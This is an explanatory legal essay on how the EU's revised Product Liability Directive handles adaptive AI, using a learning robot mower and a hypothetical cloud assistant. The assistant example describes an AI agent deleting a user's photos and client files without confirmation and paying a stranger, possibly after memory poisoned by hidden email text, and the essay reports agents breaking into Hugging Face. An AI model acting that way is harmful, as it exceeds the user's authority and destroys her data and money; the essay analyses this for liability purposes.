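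The mower probably falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. According to Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, a change counts as a substantial modification under that Regulation if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The Directive's own fallback test also excludes foreseen changes. Under any of these tests, learning that the manufacturer foresaw may never restart the ten-year liability period, however much the product changes.

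Manufacturers can therefore influence how long they are liable by what they write in the initial assessment. CERRE calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice, though it is discussing safety duties, not compensation. Suppose the mower's manufacturer recorded in 2027 that the machine might learn to run anywhere from 5 to 30 centimetres from the edge. Running at 5 centimetres would then be a foreseen change and would not restart the ten-year period. But the same document would help a child injured within that period, because it would show that the manufacturer had considered this distance and allowed it. If the assessment had covered only 20 to 30 centimetres, the drift to 5 would be unforeseen, and a new period might begin when the mower became dangerous.

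Gradual change also makes it hard for a court to fix the day on which a new period begins. Ferrario describes a hospital system for ranking emergency patients that its provider retrains overnight for about a month. The provider insists it is still the same system, while many clinicians think it has become a different one. For a mower that moves outwards by a few millimetres a week, an expert would need records showing when it passed the limit in the risk assessment.

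A product can become riskier even if nobody has modified it. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate on the ward. A planned update to the first system changes the risk scores, which may make the alarm system less accurate because it relies on them. Possibly neither system has been substantially modified, so neither would get a new ten-year period. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act.

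### The ten-year limit

Under Article 17, the right to compensation ends ten years after the product came onto the market, unless the injured person has started legal proceedings by then. The limit is 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Lawmakers reasoned in recital 57 that unlimited liability would be unreasonable because products age and safety standards rise. Injured people must also sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable (Article 16).

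Suppose that a family buys a robot mower directly from its manufacturer on 1 March 2027, and that it injures a child on 15 June 2038. (If the manufacturer had first supplied the mower to a dealer, the ten years would have started on that earlier date.)

| Changes between 2027 and 2038 | Right to compensation ends | Claim for the 2038 injury |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates and foreseen learning only | 1 March 2037 | None under the Directive |
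| Substantial modification on 1 June 2031 | 1 June 2041 | Possible if the family sues in time |

Without a substantial modification, the right to compensation ends 15 months before the accident, even though the manufacturer still controls the mower and may have updated it the week before it happened. The 25-year limit for injuries that are slow to appear does not apply, because a cut foot is obvious at once. The family could still claim under national law, for example by proving that the manufacturer was careless.

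The modification in 2031 might be an update that lets the mower trim along walls, a task that the original risk assessment did not cover. The family then has a claim, but slightly less than three years to bring it. If they knew all the relevant facts on the day of the accident, the three-year period would run until 15 June 2041, two weeks after their right to compensation expires.

Article 17 does not require the injury to result from the modification. Because the whole mower counts as a new product, the update could also revive claims about an original part, such as a badly designed blade guard. Another company that modified the mower outside the manufacturer's control could avoid liability by proving the defect was in a part it had not affected (Article 11(1)(g)), but the original manufacturer has no such defence.

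While the Directive was still in draft, the European Law Institute, an association of European lawyers, proposed a different rule for machine learning, which lawmakers did not adopt. As Izquierdo Grau describes it, the ten-year limit would have protected a manufacturer only if it could prove that the defect was already in the product when it came onto the market. Manufacturers usually try to prove the opposite. To rely on the limit, the mower company would have had to show that its own design was unsafe from the start.

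Izquierdo Grau proposes reading Article 17 together with Article 7(2)(e), so that the ten years begin only when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. The family would then have a claim in 2038 even without a modification. The argument is that a product can learn something dangerous in its eleventh year as easily as in its second, while the manufacturer can still correct it.

The proposal to start the period when the manufacturer loses control is hard to defend as an interpretation of the present law. Article 17 lists the dates from which the period runs, and loss of control is not among them, although lawmakers used that moment in Article 7. Recital 58 also rules out an extension for ordinary updates. The proposal has more appeal as a reform, but the period might never begin for a product that the manufacturer can always update, and companies could start it by cutting off updates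 to old machines that people still use. Izquierdo Grau accepts that ten years may be long enough, since technology soon becomes obsolete and a fixed limit makes liability easier to insure.

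## Do the rules fit AI agents that adapt in use?

An adaptive agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools over many steps and whose behaviour changes with use. It can cause many kinds of harm besides physical harm, whereas a robot mower can learn only a few things and most of the harm it can do is physical.

Suppose a freelance translator subscribes to a cloud-based AI assistant that can access her files, email and bank account. For months she approves its suggestions to delete old duplicates, and the assistant stores a note that it may delete old files without asking. It has also saved a stranger's account number under her roofer's name. One night it deletes eight years of family photos and the files of three clients, and sends the stranger the 4,000 euros she owes the roofer.

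### Why the rules seem to fit

The assistant is a product even though the translator never receives a copy of it, because the Directive covers cloud software. Practitioners read the Directive the same way. *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists both standalone AI systems and AI components of other products among the products covered. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), a chart for the privacy association IAPP, lists software as a service.

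The company behind the assistant keeps control of it because the company can update it at any time. The company therefore usually cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale. It also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the assistant wrote the harmful note by itself.

Izquierdo Grau argues for concentrating liability on the manufacturer because it can correct what a product has learned. That argument is even stronger for a cloud agent than for a mower. The company can notice that several customers are losing files and change the software for all of them the same day, while the translator cannot inspect how the assistant uses its notes.

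### Change without an event

Suppose an AI assistant asks before deleting certain files in March but deletes such files without asking by October, although its parameters haven't changed and nobody has released an update. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of change emergent behavioural drift. Drift can occur when an agent discovers new ways to combine its tools, or builds up a memory across sessions that gradually changes what it does. The paper distinguishes drift from behaviour that the provider foresaw and tested, such as choosing from a documented set of tools, and from learning that updates the parameters.

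They argue that EU product safety law was not designed for drift. Their main evidence is the test for software changes in the Blue Guide, the European Commission's non-binding guide to product rules. The test has three conditions. Two are that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate the change and that the change creates a different hazard or a greater risk. These closely match the Directive's own fallback test for a substantial modification. The third is that someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

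The test suits a firmware update, which has a date and known contents. An agent that drifts has no single moment of modification, and its behaviour may move outside the range that its provider assessed. It is also unclear whether a change in one customer's agent means that anyone has made it available again. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the current framework.

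The mismatch is a serious problem for safety law, because a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, and the provider has to know when to carry one out. It matters much less for compensation. The translator has to prove that the assistant lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, but not that anyone modified it. The company is liable whether the defect existed in March or developed by October.

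Drift makes the rules hard to apply where liability depends on a substantial modification, mainly in deciding whether a new ten-year period has begun or another company has become the manufacturer. For cloud agents, even the start of the first ten-year period is uncertain. Each mower reaches the market separately, but thousands of subscribers may use the same running software. The Directive does not explain whether that software reaches the market once, at its launch, or again with each new subscription.

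Drift also makes evidence harder to obtain. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers keep dated copies of an agent's memory, tools and rules, because otherwise they cannot tell a real shift from ordinary variation. These records would let the translator show when the harmful note appeared, but the Directive does not require companies to keep them.

The paper also concludes that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. That conclusion was premature because the AI Act's high-risk duties were not due to apply until August 2026, four months after the paper appeared, and lawmakers have since postponed them. An ordinary personal assistant would probably not be a high-risk system anyway.

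More importantly for the translator, the paper also argues that the EU's General Product Safety Regulation probably doesn't cover agents outside physical consumer products, and that the Cyber Resilience Act deals only with cybersecurity. If so, the assistant may not have broken any general safety rule, and she would lose one of the easier ways to establish a defect.

### Who changed the agent?

Several companies may be able to change the same agent. In the translator's case, one company supplies the language model, another builds the assistant on top of it, and a third supplies the connection to her photo storage. The Directive's rules lead to roughly these results:

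| Who makes the change | Example | Who is liable if the change makes the agent defective |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Replaces the underlying model | The agent builder, and the model provider if the model itself is defective |
| Agent builder | Lets stored notes override a confirmation step | The agent builder |
| Business customer | Retrains the agent and offers it to clients | The customer, if the change is substantial and outside the builder's control |
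| Private user | Approves a series of deletions | The agent builder, possibly for a reduced sum if the user was negligent |
| Maker of an outside tool | Supplies a faulty storage connector | The toolmaker, and the builder if it consented to the connection |

CERRE gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer one. If a model provider replaces the model remotely, the agent can change overnight without its builder doing anything. The builder is probably still liable, because by choosing a component that someone else updates, it consented to those updates.

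Under Article 8(1)(b), the model provider is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. But the provider has a defence if the fault lay in the assistant's design. For example, if one builder lets a model delete files permanently without confirmation, that does not necessarily make the model unsafe.

Business customers are harder to classify. Under Article 8(2), a company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. An open interface alone is not consent (recital 18), but a builder that sells retraining as a service and runs it on its own servers does much more than provide an interface, so it should remain liable for the result.

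A small change that the builder did not authorise could leave a gap in liability. The customer who made it would not become a manufacturer, because the modification was not substantial. The builder could argue that the defect came from training data that someone else added after the sale. The injured person's best reply would be that a safe agent should have had limits that a small amount of retraining could not remove.

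CERRE identifies a related problem in the AI Act, which treats a company as the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. This rule fits poorly when an agent takes on a high-risk task that nobody chose for it. Product liability avoids the problem because the agent's builder is its manufacturer from the start and keeps that role if nobody else qualifies as a new manufacturer.

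The builder's liability for outside tools depends largely on how it presents them. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television advertised with a video application that the buyer must download from another company's website. The television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the application, together with the company that made it. A builder that advertises its assistant with a particular photo service is in a similar position. A connector that the translator found herself is like the mower's weather stations, and the builder is not liable for it. But the assistant itself may still be defective, because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it (Article 7(2)(d)).

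An attacker may also have changed the agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) warns that memory can carry compromised information from one session to the next. The note about deleting files might have come from hidden text in an email that the assistant read weeks earlier. If this weakness made the assistant less safe than people are entitled to expect, the attacker's part in the damage does not reduce the company's liability.

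The translator would have the least protection if she had assembled the agent herself from free and open-source software that volunteers supply outside any commercial activity, because there might be no manufacturer to sue.

### Software in action or mere information?

Information is not a product under recital 13, and much of what AI systems produce is text. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, which had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

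Izquierdo Grau doubts that the Directive covers a chatbot supplied as a service. The paper notes that if a user with a fever asks a chatbot for medical advice and the answer causes harm, the manufacturer of the user's phone or computer is not liable. That is right, but it leaves open whether the chatbot's provider is liable. The paper also suggests that AI systems count as products only when they form part of a device. This conflicts with recital 13, which expressly includes standalone software and software as a service.

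It is harder to decide whether the chatbot's answer counts as information. A provider could compare it to the horseradish column, since in both cases the reader decides whether to follow the advice. The user could reply that recital 13 excludes the content of files such as e-books, which someone wrote in advance, while a chatbot produces its answer by running software. The user's argument is stronger if the software calculates a dose from the patient's weight than if it repeats a general statement about fever.

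This problem often doesn't arise with agents because they act. When the assistant deletes a photo, the software causes the damage directly, without anyone deciding to follow a recommendation. This is the kind of damage recital 13 describes software causing "through its execution". The exclusion could still matter if the assistant only advised the translator to delete a folder and she did so herself.

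### Which of the translator's losses count?

Assume that the translator can prove a defect, for instance that nothing stopped the assistant from permanently deleting files without her confirmation. The Directive treats her three losses differently:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Family photos | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost | They are private data |
| Client files | No | She used them for professional purposes |
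| 4,000 euros | No | The loss is purely financial |

The compensation for the photos may still be small. If a specialist recovers them for 600 euros, the company owes her that sum. If they are permanently lost, their market value is probably close to zero, and most of her loss is emotional. She can get compensation for that only if national law allows it, so the amount could differ between member states. She could claim for a medically recognised psychological illness, but not for ordinary sadness. A family photo that she also used on her business website would not count, because the Directive excludes data with any professional use.

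Because of that exclusion, she also can't claim for the client files or the fees she lost with them. In recital 22, European Union lawmakers justified the exclusion as a way to avoid too many lawsuits. This is odd for someone who works alone from home, since the Directive does cover damage to a laptop used for both work and leisure.

The payment to the stranger damaged neither property nor data. As an example of strict liability under the Directive, Nannini and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent uses outdated data to recommend selling an investment and the client loses money. Their example is mistaken because recital 24 excludes pure economic loss.

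The translator could try to recover the money from the stranger, or sue the company under their contract or national liability law. The Directive leaves such claims intact, but its ban on contract terms that limit liability does not cover them, so the company's terms of service may limit her claim as far as consumer law allows. Her bank may not reimburse her either. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses themselves.

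Many AI agents mainly risk causing financial loss or unfair treatment. The common uses that Nannini and colleagues list include issuing refunds, ranking job applicants and paying invoices, where mistakes usually do this kind of harm. The financial loss often falls on a business, which cannot claim under the Directive. The limits on compensable harm are therefore a bigger obstacle to claims than drift.

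### The dispute over further rules

The Commission originally planned a second law for some of these cases. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue under national rules that require fault. Both companies and individuals could have claimed for any type of damage that national law compensates. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault caused the harm. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

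While the withdrawal was still under discussion, law professor Andrea Bertolini examined both laws for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2025) argues that the revised Product Liability Directive could supplement other liability rules but is inadequate as the main European remedy for harm from AI. Claimants must still prove a defect, and manufacturers keep important defences. A request for evidence can become a costly dispute, and Bertolini expects courts to apply the vague presumptions differently.

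The study also distinguishes a lack of safety from poor performance. It describes a scanner that short-circuits and injures a patient as defective, but diagnostic software that misses a tumour as possibly just performing badly. This distinction is probably too sharp, because Article 7(2)(i) requires courts to consider whether a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage failed to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a patient could argue that tumour-detection software is similar.

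Bertolini recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the injured person. The operator would be the party that controls the system and benefits from it economically, and it could then recover money from others in the supply chain. Claimants would avoid much of the argument about who changed an agent. But the rule would probably not help the translator, because her assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

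According to the study, withdrawing the 2022 proposal would lead member states to adopt conflicting rules, but reviving it unchanged would be even worse, because the original text would bring similar uncertainty and obstruct better legislation later.

The dispute returned to the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right opposed more regulation and argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended its decision.

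The phone-charger comparison does not support new rules for injuries and damaged property, because the revised Directive already makes AI manufacturers liable for both. There is a case for new rules where the loss is purely financial. Kokalari's argument also has a weakness, because the AI Act imposes safety duties on companies but gives injured people no right to compensation, and its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

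Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with agents have intensified the debate about harm before commercial release. Stanciuc mentions one from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Directive offers little in such cases because it covers only products that have reached the market or entered service, and a company whose systems an agent breaks into cannot claim under it.

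Bringing back the 2022 proposal could make it easier for the translator to sue for the client files and the 4,000 euros, but she would still have to prove that the company was at fault, and national law would have to allow compensation for such losses.
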